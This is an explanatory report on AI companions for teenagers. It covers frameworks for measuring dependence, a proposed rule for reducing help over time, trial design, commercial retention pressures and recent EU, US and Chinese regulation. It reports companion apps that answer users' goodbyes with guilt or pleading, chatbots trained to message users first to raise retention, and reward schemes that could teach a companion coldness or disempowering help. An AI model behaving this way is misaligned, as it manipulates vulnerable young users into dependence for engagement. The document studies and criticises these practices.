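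A decision counts towards Aut only if the user freely asked for the guidance or agreed with it, her own goals shaped it, and she weighed it up before acting. Each condition scores 1 or 0, and the scores are multiplied, so a decision that fails any condition scores 0. A girl who asks whether to forgive a friend and then sends the companion's suggested message without reading it fails the third condition.

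Under Soc, if σ0 is zero, the user must feel at least as connected to other people at the end as she did at the start.

Wang and colleagues don't give values for the three limits. They want developers to work these out with users, clinicians and affected communities, and to let users see and adjust them.

### Why a ceiling doesn't make reliance fade

Suppose the limit δ is 0.4, and a girl takes 40% of her upsets to a companion at 14 and still does at 17. She has stayed within the limit for all three years. Because Dep is an average, her reliance could even have grown within the limit. If she took 20% of her upsets to the companion at first and 60% by the end, rising steadily, the average would still be about 40%.

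The framework rewards growth in the user's abilities, since these count towards the long-term benefit. A girl who copes better may well turn to the companion less, but the framework doesn't require this.

Wang and colleagues don't see that as a flaw, because they treat reliance and autonomy as separate and accept reliance that the user endorses. A woman could consult her companion about every serious quarrel until she was 40 and still get a perfect score for Aut, as long as she chose to ask, pursued her own goals and thought about the advice. She might exceed the ceiling on Dep, but she could ask for a higher one. The framework therefore allows for lasting support as well as fading.

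Endorsement is a less convincing safeguard for a 14-year-old. She may sincerely want the companion's advice on every quarrel partly because she has never found out how well she would manage without it.

A developer could reduce reliance by lowering the limit δ every school term. But the limit would tighten whether or not the young person could cope, which is much the same problem as ending the companion on a fixed date.

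### A rule that follows ability

A companion with a fading goal should help less with a particular skill as the young person gets better at it without help. If she doesn't improve, it should keep helping as much as before, and if she runs into trouble after it has cut back, it should help more again.

As an illustration, imagine a 14-year-old who asks a companion for help after quarrels with her friends. The companion has three levels of help:

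1. It suggests what she could do.
2. It asks for her own plan and comments on it.
3. It leaves the quarrel to her and only asks afterwards how it went.

The companion moves to the next level after she has handled three quarrels well, and goes back one level after a setback. "Well" can't just mean that her friend forgave her, because that is partly up to the friend. It could mean that she said what was bothering her without insulting anyone, or that she asked someone she trusts for help. A year might go like this:

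| Quarrel | The companion's help | What she does | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Suggests what to do | Adapts the suggestions and talks to her friend each time | Companion moves to commenting on her plan |
| 4 | Comments on her plan | Waits a day, then talks to her friend | Nothing |
| 5 | Comments on her plan | Insults her friend in the group chat | Companion goes back to suggestions |
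| 6 to 8 | Suggests what to do | Handles all three well | Companion moves to commenting on her plan |
| 9 to 11 | Comments on her plan | Handles all three well, once after talking to her aunt | Companion moves to asking afterwards |
| 12 | Only asks afterwards | Rings her friend before telling the companion about the quarrel | Nothing |

By the twelfth quarrel she needs less help with quarrels, though she might still open the app as often as before to talk about films or her day.

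The first three successes don't show that she can manage alone, because the companion supplied the ideas, as the chatbot did for the students practising mathematics. Each reduction in help therefore tests whether she can. Under the rule, the companion restores the help after one setback, so a failed test does little harm.

The rule is also untested. It resembles the tutors' rule in the block-building experiment. That rule showed no advantage when researchers repeated the experiment. This version waits for three successes instead of reacting to each one, but nobody knows whether three is the right number.

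The companion should respond to her feelings equally warmly at every level. If she arrives in tears at the third level, it can acknowledge how much the quarrel hurt before letting her decide what to do next. It should ask how things went only when she next opens the app, because a companion that messages first is harder to leave.

She will sometimes ask for a suggestion after the companion has stopped offering them. Refusing might send her to another chatbot, or frustrate her as much as the Korean pupils who wanted their chatbot to write the sentence. The companion could ask once for her own idea, then help if she still wanted it, and not count that quarrel towards the next reduction. This would leave a similar loophole to the button in Study mode. The loophole defeats the purpose for homework, but a distressed teenager may have a good reason to use it.

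### When to suspend the rule

The companion should stop applying the rule in a crisis. If the girl mentions suicide, or if what she calls a quarrel turns out to be an older boyfriend threatening her, she needs direct help at once, including a crisis line and an adult who can act. The companion should not count anything she does during the crisis as a success or a setback. Afterwards it could start again by offering suggestions, since she may be less able to cope for a while.

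A companion has to recognise a crisis before it can suspend anything. Anthropic uses a classifier, a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so that it can point people to support. Such systems can fail. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made across the mental health conditions tested.

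The companion should suspend the rule on fairly weak evidence of a crisis. Giving a girl some advice she didn't need is less harmful than missing a crisis, which could leave her to make her own plan when she is least able to.

### Why rewarding lower use would teach coldness

A developer might prefer a simpler rule that rewards the companion whenever a young person uses it less. Developers often train models by scoring their replies and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Under this rule, the companion would learn to give whatever kind of reply made people write to it less.

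Suppose two companions each bring a girl's messages down from 100 a week to 20. One helps her make up with her friends, while the other answers everything with one flat sentence until she gives up. If the reward depends only on the number of messages, both companions earn the same amount.

Training a companion to reduce use would probably make it cold before it made it good at helping users with their friendships. A flat reply puts most people off straight away, whereas helping a girl repair a friendship takes weeks and depends on the friend. In Kirk's trial, adults who talked to the colder versions were less inclined to seek AI companionship in future, so coldness may well reduce use. But it would also drive away a girl in serious trouble, and her silence would appear as a success in the developer's figures.

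The framework from Wang and colleagues could run into a version of this problem. One way they suggest to enforce the ceiling on reliance is to subtract a penalty from the benefit during training:

penalty = λ1 × (Dep − δ)

λ1 sets the severity of the penalty. The usual methods for solving such problems reduce λ1 to zero once reliance is comfortably below the ceiling. If a developer kept λ1 fixed, the companion would continue to be rewarded for every further drop in reliance, whatever caused it. The rewards for empathy and growing ability would counteract this only if the developer could measure both well.

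It would be safer to reward a companion when a young person handles a quarrel well with less help, and not for lower use alone. But the companion could learn to coax the young person into saying that everything had gone well, so someone else would need to check whether it had.

### Who sets the pace

The company writes the rule, but it shouldn't be the only one to decide when a teenager is ready to rely on its companion less. OpenAI addresses a general form of this problem in its October 2026 Model Spec, warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Under the spec, the model can raise things the user may have overlooked and help her reflect, but should not treat its own prediction as her decision.

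With the 14-year-old, the companion should therefore propose each reduction in help openly. It could point out that she sorted out the last three quarrels mostly by herself and ask whether she would like to plan how to handle the next one herself. Reducing its help without telling her would be a mistake even if the timing were perfect, because she might conclude that it had lost interest in her.

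If a teenager can always say no to less help, she may never try it. The companion could accept her refusal and suggest less help again after a few more quarrels. That would be slower than an automatic rule, and some teenagers would keep the first level of help for years. It is still the better choice for most 14-year-olds, because reducing help against their wishes may send them to another chatbot.

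Many companion apps run on a model that another company built, so it also matters who can override the rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. Neither the app's maker nor the user can override system-level rules, which can vary with the user's age. The next level is defaults that the app's maker can change, followed by defaults that the user can change by asking. The lowest level is guidelines that hints in the conversation can override.

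If fading were only a guideline, the companion could drop it when a girl wrote "just tell me what to say". If fading were set at the system level, the companion might refuse her when she had good reason to ask. One solution would be to split the rule so that neither the app's maker nor the user could switch off the crisis exception or the requirement to stay warm, but the user could change how much help she got with quarrels.

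A young person's age should affect who decides whether the companion reduces its help more than how fast it does so. The study of Czech pupils found no age at which leaning on friends instead of parents became safer, and 14-year-olds differ widely in how well they handle a quarrel. But a six-year-old with a talking toy can't sensibly agree to a plan for needing it less. Her parents should decide, and they could help her with quarrels themselves. OpenAI's teen principles don't cover children under 13, and the American Psychological Association recommends more protection for younger users.

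A parent and an 11-year-old girl might agree on the starting level. At 14, she should be able to accept or refuse each change, and by 17 the choice should be almost entirely hers, which brings her close to the adult reliance that Wang and colleagues accept.

Parents of teenagers could know that a companion uses a fading rule without seeing the current level of help. If a mother could see the level go back to suggestions, she would learn that her daughter had had a setback, which might have been a quarrel with the mother herself. The exception would again be a crisis, when an adult may need to know.

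These age rules don't work if the company has the wrong age for the user. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and told ChatGPT that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teen version.

### A child with nobody else to turn to

The girl in the example has an aunt, but a ceiling on reliance could harm a boy with no friends and no adult he trusts. If δ is 0.4, he could stay within the limit only by handling six in ten of his upsets alone, which is not what supporters of fading want.

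Wang and colleagues recognise that reliance means something different for people with little access to human support. They also warn that a badly timed attempt to end support or reconnect someone with others can disrupt the help that person has. Developers should therefore not apply the same ceiling to every child.

The companion could still reduce its help with particular skills, so that this boy has a chance to learn to start a conversation at lunch without a script. But it should stay just as available for comfort and help him find at least one person he can talk to. OpenAI's rule about encouraging offline relationships only helps if the companion is more specific than "talk to a trusted adult", which a boy who doesn't have one may hear as another rejection. It could ask which teacher has been kind to him, help him write a two-line note to the school counsellor, or explain what happens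 when someone rings a helpline.

If he does see the counsellor, the companion shouldn't cut back after just one meeting. The counsellor may be busy the following week, or he may not like her.

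## How to measure whether a young person needs the companion less

Nobody has yet shown that any AI product makes young people need it less. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and counted 52 measures meant to protect young people. Researchers had evaluated 13, another 15 were designs or working systems that nobody had evaluated, and 24 were only proposals.

Many of the evaluations in the review measured the software's accuracy rather than whether it protected anyone. Some studies suggested ways to help users step back from a companion, such as natural stopping points in conversations or encouragement to contact friends. But nobody tested these for long enough to see whether attachment or dependence fell, and the same was true of scaffolding in learning tools. No study checked whether a safeguard still worked once young people had had time to find a way around it. The review covered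 English-language papers from computing venues, so it may have missed clinical trials.

### Why one number misleads

The obvious place to start is Dep, Wang and colleagues' measure of the share of upsetting episodes that someone takes to the companion. Suppose a 15-year-old has 20 such episodes in a month. She takes 12 to her companion, handles 5 alone and takes 3 to other people, so Dep is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.60. Six months later it has halved to 0.30, which could happen in at least three ways:

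| | To the companion | Alone | To people | Total | Dep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 5 | 3 | 20 | 0.60 |
| She turns to people more | 6 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 0.30 |
| She keeps more to herself | 6 | 14 | 0 | 20 | 0.30 |
| She has more to be upset about | 12 | 25 | 3 | 40 | 0.30 |

A fall in Dep is clear progress only if the young person is turning to people more. If she is keeping more to herself, she may be coping well, or she may have given up on getting help from anyone. If she has twice as much to be upset about but uses the companion as often as before, Dep has fallen only because her life has got harder.

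Wang and colleagues therefore want researchers to interpret Dep together with changes in the user's abilities, her control over her decisions and her access to human support. Reporting both the counts and the share would also help.

The company sees only the 12 episodes the girl brought to the companion and has to rely on her memory for the other eight. If she forgets four of those, Dep appears to be 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75, instead of 0.60. A short diary each evening would reduce this error. Dep also varies by chance. If each of 20 upsets had a 60% chance of going to the companion, the monthly figure would typically be off by about 0.11, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 in one month is weak evidence of a real change.

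### What usage logs miss

Usage logs record how often a young person opens a companion, how long they stay and whether they come back. The logs are easy to collect and don't depend on anyone's memory, but Wang and colleagues point out that they measure engagement, not benefit.

The content of conversations can reveal things that a count of messages would miss. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a paper on relational risks in AI companionship, one user told an AI how sad it was to be venting to it because "it feels like I have no one else". However, reading teenagers' messages is a serious intrusion, and teenagers who know that researchers are reading may stop writing such things.

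Need is difficult to infer from use, as one man's record of his panic attacks shows. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) reconstructs 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms that Pan, who has panic disorder, had over three years. He used ChatGPT in 31 of them. During one, he measured his blood pressure more than 30 times in half an hour and kept asking ChatGPT about the readings. Logs would show a very engaged user, but he was frightened, and after the first reassuring reply he measured again.

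In June 2026, by contrast, he got through symptoms around a musical performance with encouragement from his bandmates and without ChatGPT. Pan and colleagues conclude that continued use could reflect unresolved fear, while leaving the chat could make room for other activities or support. They also warn that someone may use a chatbot less only because it isn't available, for example on a flight.

Dep could have been misleading here too. Over the three years, Pan called friends and family less during attacks and often talked to ChatGPT first, which would have raised Dep. But two people close to him thought he had become better at handling familiar episodes, and he still turned to them when things were worse. His counsellor also saw improvement, but worried that replacing counselling with AI could lead him to withdraw from people.

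Logs also end with the conversation, so they may not show what the user does next. ChatGPT eventually asked Pan to stop measuring his blood pressure, but the records don't show whether he stopped. In another episode, it recommended urgent care, but he took his prescribed medication and did not go to hospital.

This is the experience of one adult, who had a psychiatrist and a counsellor and analysed his own records. It can't show how often heavy use is a sign of fear, or whether ChatGPT helped him. But it is a good reason not to treat use as a measure of need, because his use meant different things at different times.

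### Questionnaires about dependence

A questionnaire can cover things that logs don't record, such as whether someone has tried to cut down and failed. Most scales that cover such things come from research on university students. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 items on loss of control, withdrawal, using AI to change one's mood, and negative effects. The AIDep-22 scale, used in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, also covers loss of control. But some of its questions are about handing academic work to AI, so a student who never confides in a chatbot could score fairly high.

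*Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* uses a shorter, eight-item scale with no cut-off score for dependence. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* treats scores on the same scale as a measure of how much someone relies on chatbots, not as evidence of addiction. That study excluded its only respondent under 18.

Two research groups have tested scales on Chinese adolescents. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents*, gave five questions to 1,622 junior high school pupils. Yang and colleagues, whose survey linked reliance on AI to emotional abuse and neglect, also used five questions, after having experts review them and trying them out on adolescents.

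Both scales had high internal consistency, about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. Pupils who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, though that may partly be because the statements were so similar. Yang and colleagues also found that their scale correlated only weakly (0.22) with short-video addiction, so it isn't simply measuring a general inability to put down a phone.

Neither scale measures the kind of dependence that involves losing control or damaging sleep, school or relationships. Yang and colleagues say theirs measures emotional reliance. Both groups surveyed their pupils only once, so if a boy's score on Zhao and colleagues' 5-to-25 scale fell from 18 to 14, nobody could tell whether he needed AI less or had just had a good week.

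Researchers therefore have to choose between scales that cover dependence but come from studies of university students, and scales for adolescents that leave out the main signs of dependence. Before using either kind to judge a companion, they should give the scale to the same teenagers several times and check whether the scores change along with sleep, school attendance and time with friends.

### Parents, friends and real disagreements

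Parents can often tell whether a teenager is sleeping, going to school and seeing friends, even if they know little about what she does on her phone. Friends may notice other things. When Pan kept checking his heart rate, people close to him suggested, without being asked, that he take off his watch.

These reports can reduce a young person's privacy. Saha and colleagues describe research in which children, parents and experts feared that passing on what a child had told an AI could feel like a betrayal and discourage the child from confiding again. Researchers should therefore ask parents only about what the parents have seen themselves. The young person should also choose which friend the researchers contact, since contacting a friend reveals the young person's participation in the study.

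The most direct evidence is how a young person handles real people. Researchers could ask her and a friend separately about their last quarrel. They could also ask her to discuss a real disagreement with a parent for ten minutes. Someone who doesn't know whether she uses a companion could then rate how clearly she explains her side and how well she listens. This would be slow and expensive, and people tend to behave better when someone is watching. But it would test the skill itself, and Wang and colleagues believe that any claim that a chatbot has built a user's capacities needs evidence from outside her conversations with it.

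### Removal tests

In a removal test, a young person goes without the companion for a planned period so that researchers can see how she copes. It is the emotional equivalent of the mathematics exam that students took without AI. The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants shows that researchers can arrange such a break with adults.

If nothing upsetting happens for two weeks, researchers will learn little about how she handles upsets. She might also save up her problems until the companion comes back, so they should ask what she has put off. And if she feels miserable for the first few days, she may only be missing a habit.

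Removing the companion can also be frightening. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* quotes a user who had a panic attack after waking up to find the companion's site unavailable. That outage was unexpected, and a planned test could be much gentler. It could begin with a single weekend, outside exam periods, that the young person has agreed to. They should know whom to call and be free to end the test at any point. Ending it early still provides useful information and should not be treated as a failure. A young person with nobody else to talk to should not take the test until they have found someone.

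### What simulated teenagers can and can't reveal

Developers can test a companion on simulated users before any child tries it. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to play teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. The conversations were based on 106 scenarios written by clinicians and varied in how the teenager behaved, such as whether she agreed to talk to a parent.

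Without special instructions, the chatbots failed the test for emotional dependence in 54% of cases. This fell to 15% when their instructions gave the user's age and told them to avoid emotional dependence, but 67% of responses still met the standard only partly, which leaves about 18% that met it fully.

When the simulated teenager refused outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the instructions and by 1.6 points with them. A developer could use the same method to check whether a fading companion restores its help after a setback and stays warm when a user turns down advice.

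Testers can also do this with commercial apps. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), simulated users talked to Replika through paid accounts, in test scenarios of up to 15 turns. Replika expressed curiosity more often than any other emotion, and this seemed to encourage users to keep talking.

Tests with simulated teenagers cannot show whether a young person comes to need a companion less. The conversations in *SAFE-Teen* lasted at most 20 exchanges, and no adolescents checked whether the simulated teenagers were realistic. Simulated teenagers also have no real relatives to talk to and learn nothing between conversations.

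Simulated users seem especially bad at losing interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared them with real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, using 2,790 sales conversations. At the same points in the same conversations, real people who never bought anything showed resistance 25.1% of the time, while the simulated versions of them did so only 13.5% of the time. Telling the model it could be bored or impatient didn't solve the problem. Turning down a sales pitch is different from drifting away from a companion, but a developer who relied on simulated teenagers might wrongly conclude that real teenagers would all stay long enough to learn something.

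### A trial that could answer the question

A trial could combine these measures. It might recruit 14- to 17-year-olds who already use a companion every week, so that researchers would not be introducing anyone to one. They would randomly assign each teenager to one of three groups:

- **A fading companion**, which reduces its help one skill at a time.
- **An ordinary companion**, with the same model, character, memory, warmth and crisis rules, but no reduction in help.
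- **No companion**, after a month's notice.

All three groups should have the same access to a counsellor. Comparing the two companions would show the effect of fading. The group without a companion is also needed, because a fading companion could do better than an ordinary one and still be worse than none.

| Period | What happens | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Everyone uses their usual companion | Skills, friendships, sleep, loneliness and reliance |
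| Months 1 to 9 | Each group follows its assigned plan | A one-week diary of upsets every month and a questionnaire every term |
| Month 10 | Both companion groups go without | How they handle upsets and a real disagreement |
| Months 11 to 22 | Everyone chooses freely | The same outcomes after six and twelve months, and whether they went back to a companion |

The researchers should name the main outcome in advance, and the best choice would be how well the teenagers handle upsets in month 10, alone or with other people. If the fading group used its companion less but coped no better than the ordinary group, fading would have reduced use without improving the teenagers' ability to cope. By then, the group without a companion will have had nine months to get used to not having one, so its results would be easier to compare with the others' at the later follow-ups.

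Teenagers would also have nine months to find ways around the fading. For example, a boy might learn that the companion starts making suggestions again if he invents a quarrel.

The trial would need about 390 people in each of its three groups, or nearly 1,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two of them. If three in ten dropped out, researchers would have to recruit about 1,700.

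Teenagers who drop out of a study may differ from those who stay. Suppose a companion helps 50 of the 100 teenagers who start using it. If 40 of the other 50 leave the study, the companion appears to have helped 50 out of 60, or 83%. Researchers should therefore keep following teenagers who stop using their assigned companion, and compare everyone by the group they were originally assigned to. This is difficult in practice. In the study of Character.AI users, fewer than four in ten answered the second survey.

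Some teenagers in every group will use other chatbots, including some who are supposed to have no companion. Saha and colleagues warn that abrupt restrictions may push users to other systems. The diary should therefore cover every AI a teenager uses, and Dep should include upsets taken to any of them. Otherwise, a teenager who moved from the fading companion to ChatGPT would be wrongly counted as a success.

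**Stopping rules.** Researchers should end a removal period at once if a teenager mentions suicide, has a panic attack or asks to stop. An independent committee should check the results at set times and close any group in which serious harm is clearly more common. Researchers shouldn't rely on the companion alone to detect danger, because chatbots in *SAFE-Teen* failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases, even with special instructions.

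**Consent.** In both Chinese surveys, guardians gave written consent and the adolescents themselves agreed to take part. A trial that changes whom a teenager confides in should go further. Researchers should tell her at the start that her companion may reduce its help or disappear, and ask for her agreement again before the removal month. She should be able to leave the study without losing the companion. Asking for parents' consent may exclude teenagers who hide their companion from their parents, and some of them may be among the most reliant.

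### How a company could game each measure

A company that wanted to look successful could improve almost any of these figures without helping anyone.

| Measure | How to improve the figure without helping | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Make replies colder, or move conversations to another of its apps | Ask users about every chatbot they use |
| Dep | Encourage users to record trivial upsets they handled alone | Publish the counts, and define an upset in advance |
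| Questionnaires | Survey users straight after a pleasant chat, or only those who stay | Fix the timing, and include people who have left |
| Reports from parents | Send parents cheerful progress reports just before the survey | Ask about sleep, school and friends instead of the product |
| Removal tests | Hold them in a quiet holiday week | Let the researchers choose the dates |
| Skill with people | Coach users on the exact task that raters will score | Keep the task secret and vary it |
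| Simulated users | Train the companion on the published scenarios | Hold some scenarios back |
| The trial | Compare the fading companion with an unusually bad ordinary one | Keep the two identical apart from the fading |

Dep is especially easy to manipulate. If the 15-year-old still took 12 upsets to her companion but the app persuaded her to also record 20 small annoyances she had handled herself, Dep would fall from 0.60 to 0.30 without any change in her life.

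Several measures together are harder to game than one. Recording more annoyances would not help a young person in a real disagreement with her mother, and making the companion colder might lead her to use it less but would probably not leave her with more people to talk to.

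## How retention incentives work against the goal, and what could protect it

Companies that make AI companions have a strong reason to game measures of whether young users come to need their companions less. Most of these companies depend on retention, the share of users who keep using a product over time, and a teenager who outgrows her companion lowers retention as much as one who quits because she dislikes it.

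### What successful fading would cost a company

Suppose a companion costs $10 a month. If the same share of users leaves every month, the average stay in months is 1 divided by that share.

| Illustration (invented figures) | Ordinary companion | Same companion with successful fading |
|---|---|---|
| Users who leave each month | 5% | 10% |
| Average stay | 20 months | 10 months |
| Revenue from an average user | $200 | $100 |

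Because its product worked, the company earns 100 dollars per user instead of 200. Recommendations could make up the loss. If half of users each brought in one new user, and half of those newcomers did the same, and so on, each original user would eventually account for 200 dollars again. But a 15-year-old who has stopped needing a chatbot for company may not recommend it, because her classmates would then know she had used one.

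The conflict is milder if the companion reduces its help with only one skill at a time. A girl who no longer needs help with quarrels may keep her subscription to talk about films, and she costs the company less if she writes less often. The conflict is sharper if the company relies on advertising, because it then loses income whenever she spends her evening elsewhere. Bernstein (2026) writes in *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, that companion companies are increasingly turning to advertising.

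Companies seem to depend heavily on the minority of users who stay and pay. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, cites industry estimates that people downloaded companion apps 118 million times in 2024 and that the apps would earn just over $120 million in 2025. Although the two figures cover different years, they work out to about a dollar per download, so most people who try a companion probably pay nothing.

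The most frequent users may also be those who most need other support. Claypool describes internal research at Replika that found heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma or divorce. Replika's executives considered turning the app into a mental health product but decided against it. The company's founder mentioned the health and publicity risks of "catering to people on the edge".

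### How the pressure reaches a conversation

A companion can become hard to leave even if no one at the company wants teenagers to depend on it. Suppose a product team tests two replies to "good night". One wishes the user a good sleep, and the other adds, "You never told me what happened with Maya." If more users come back the next day after the second reply, the team adopts it. After a hundred such tests, the companion may be very hard to leave, even though every change looked friendly.

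In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. Some responded with guilt, neediness or a hint that the user was about to miss something. Bernstein quotes one example: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" In experiments with adults, manipulative replies kept people chatting after they had tried to leave, mainly because they were curious or angry. The replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

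A company's choice of metric therefore matters. A team that wants more minutes per day would keep the pleading reply, while a team that wants users to stay for a year might drop it. Neither team would have a reason to help anyone outgrow the companion.

Notifications are a more direct way to bring users back. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

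Training can have a similar effect even if a company ignores retention, because developers often train models on scores based on users' ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting people's beliefs, values or actions, for example by writing personal messages for them to send. Users tended to rate these potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others. Training a companion on such ratings could teach it to write a girl's apology for her, because she would probably rate a finished message more highly than a question about what she wanted to say.

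This finding concerns the potential for harm, and people may approve of a conversation because it helped them. But it is a good reason not to treat a teenager's approval as evidence that a companion is making her more capable.

A company that resists these pressures may lose users to one that doesn't. Bernstein considers this a structural problem that no company can solve alone. OpenAI's experience in August 2025 gives her argument some support. According to Claypool, OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model, faced a backlash from users who had become attached to it, and restored access for paying users. Rules that apply to every company would reduce this pressure.

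### The EU KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) points out that the proposal sets a minimum age for social media but treats chatbots differently.

Article 14 covers both AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains its main requirements:

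- Companies must avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, a chatbot may not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- Companies must assess risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, but micro and small enterprises don't have to do the monitoring.
- Social networks, video platforms and games may not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

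Article 14 forbids designs that are likely to make users emotionally dependent, but it does not require a companion to gradually reduce its help. A companion could give a boy the same amount of help at 17 as at 13 and still comply.

A company could also comply on paper without changing much. Roeingh notes that a chatbot can feel like a friend without calling itself one, by being consistently empathic and agreeable. Models can learn this behaviour in training, which Article 14 doesn't expressly address. The monitoring exemption is another weakness, because dependence may take months to appear. EU law normally defines small enterprises by staff and turnover, so a start-up with a dozen employees could have a great many young users and still qualify.

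The memory rule could prevent a companion from fading at all. In the earlier example, the companion reduced its help after a girl had handled three quarrels well. To do that, it had to remember the quarrels. Roeingh describes the rule as covering information and analysis from earlier conversations, so even storing only her current level of help might break it.

There may be ways around this. The girl could choose the level in the settings, or keep her own notes and show them to the companion when she wanted. The words "by default" may allow her or her parents to switch memory on, though a company could then press every user to do so. A company might argue that tracking progress is necessary for safety, but if regulators accepted that, almost any use of memory would qualify.

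The Commission has a reasonable case for limiting memory, since stored conversations contain sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns. But the evidence that memory makes people more attached is weak. In Kirk's month-long trial with adults, memory mostly made no difference to how much they liked the AI. A better rule would let a companion keep a short record of a young person's progress, which she could read and delete, and bar the company from using that record for anything else.

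In November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). Parental consent may protect children less than it appears to. Galissaire cites a survey in which 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to their parents.

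A report for the European Commission recommended requiring companies to prove their services are safe for minors, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). For AI companions, this would mean companies have to address the lack of long-term evidence, instead of leaving children to bear the risk.

### Twelve American states, then two stricter laws

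By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. All except New York's and Rhode Island's also add duties towards minors. The details vary, but these ten laws generally require companies to take reasonable measures against manipulative ways of maximising engagement, such as points or rewards, and against emotional manipulation and dependency, such as a chatbot discouraging a child from asking adults for help.

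These laws come closest to a ban on engagement techniques aimed at minors, but they don't ask companies to make anyone less reliant. The term "reasonable measures" is also vague enough that a company could remove its points and badges, keep the question about Maya, and argue that it had complied. Most of the laws apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor, which gives companies an incentive not to check ages carefully. Colorado, however, requires them to make a commercially reasonable effort to estimate users' ages.

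Connecticut is stricter. It bars a company from offering a companion to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. This makes it harder for the company to excuse itself by listing the precautions it took.

California passed another law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. Like Character.AI's earlier daily limit, the new limit only restricts time, and a teenager can get around it by opening a second app. California also imposed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, DanvilleSanRamon reports.

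New York's law goes further in restricting what a chatbot can say. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. These include claiming human emotions, implying a personal relationship, making emotional appeals and flattering the user. Companies can face penalties of up to 25,000 dollars per violation, and a court can order them to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

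The list bars replies that optimise engagement when this overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, so a company could still optimise engagement within those guardrails. The ban on emotional appeals would cover "please don't leave", but a cheerful question that keeps a girl talking might be legal.

The law could also rule out much of what a fading companion needs to do:

| What the companion might do | EU proposal | New York law |
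|---|---|---|
| Count quarrels she handled well over several months | Barred by default | Barred |
| Take account of suicidal thoughts she mentioned yesterday | Allowed for safety | Barred after 12 hours or in a new session |
| Ask about her feelings without a prompt | Allowed unless likely to create dependence | Barred if it goes beyond a direct response |
| Present itself as a mentor | Allowed unless likely to create dependence | Probably barred |

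The second row is the most worrying. New York's memory rule covers information about a user's mental health and has no exception for safety. A girl might tell a chatbot on Monday night that she wants to die, and on Tuesday it would have to respond to her as if she hadn't. The last row affects the whole comparison with a good teacher or parent, because a chatbot is not allowed to imply that it has a professional relationship with a minor or the role of an authority figure.

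In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Governor Hochul as saying that minors would no longer have access to "chatbots that pretend to be their friends". She does not seem to want better companions for minors, so the law is closer to the view that they should have no companions than to the view that companions should become less needed. A policy analyst told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Cautious companies will probably make their chatbots for New York teenagers quite impersonal.

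The state laws may also face federal opposition. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in 2026. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had published a draft in December 2025 that addressed dependence more directly than the American laws do. The draft prohibited companies from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and required them to assess how dependent users were becoming and step in when they saw signs of addiction. It also covered reminders during long sessions, an easy way to leave, and guardians' consent before minors used AI for emotional companionship.

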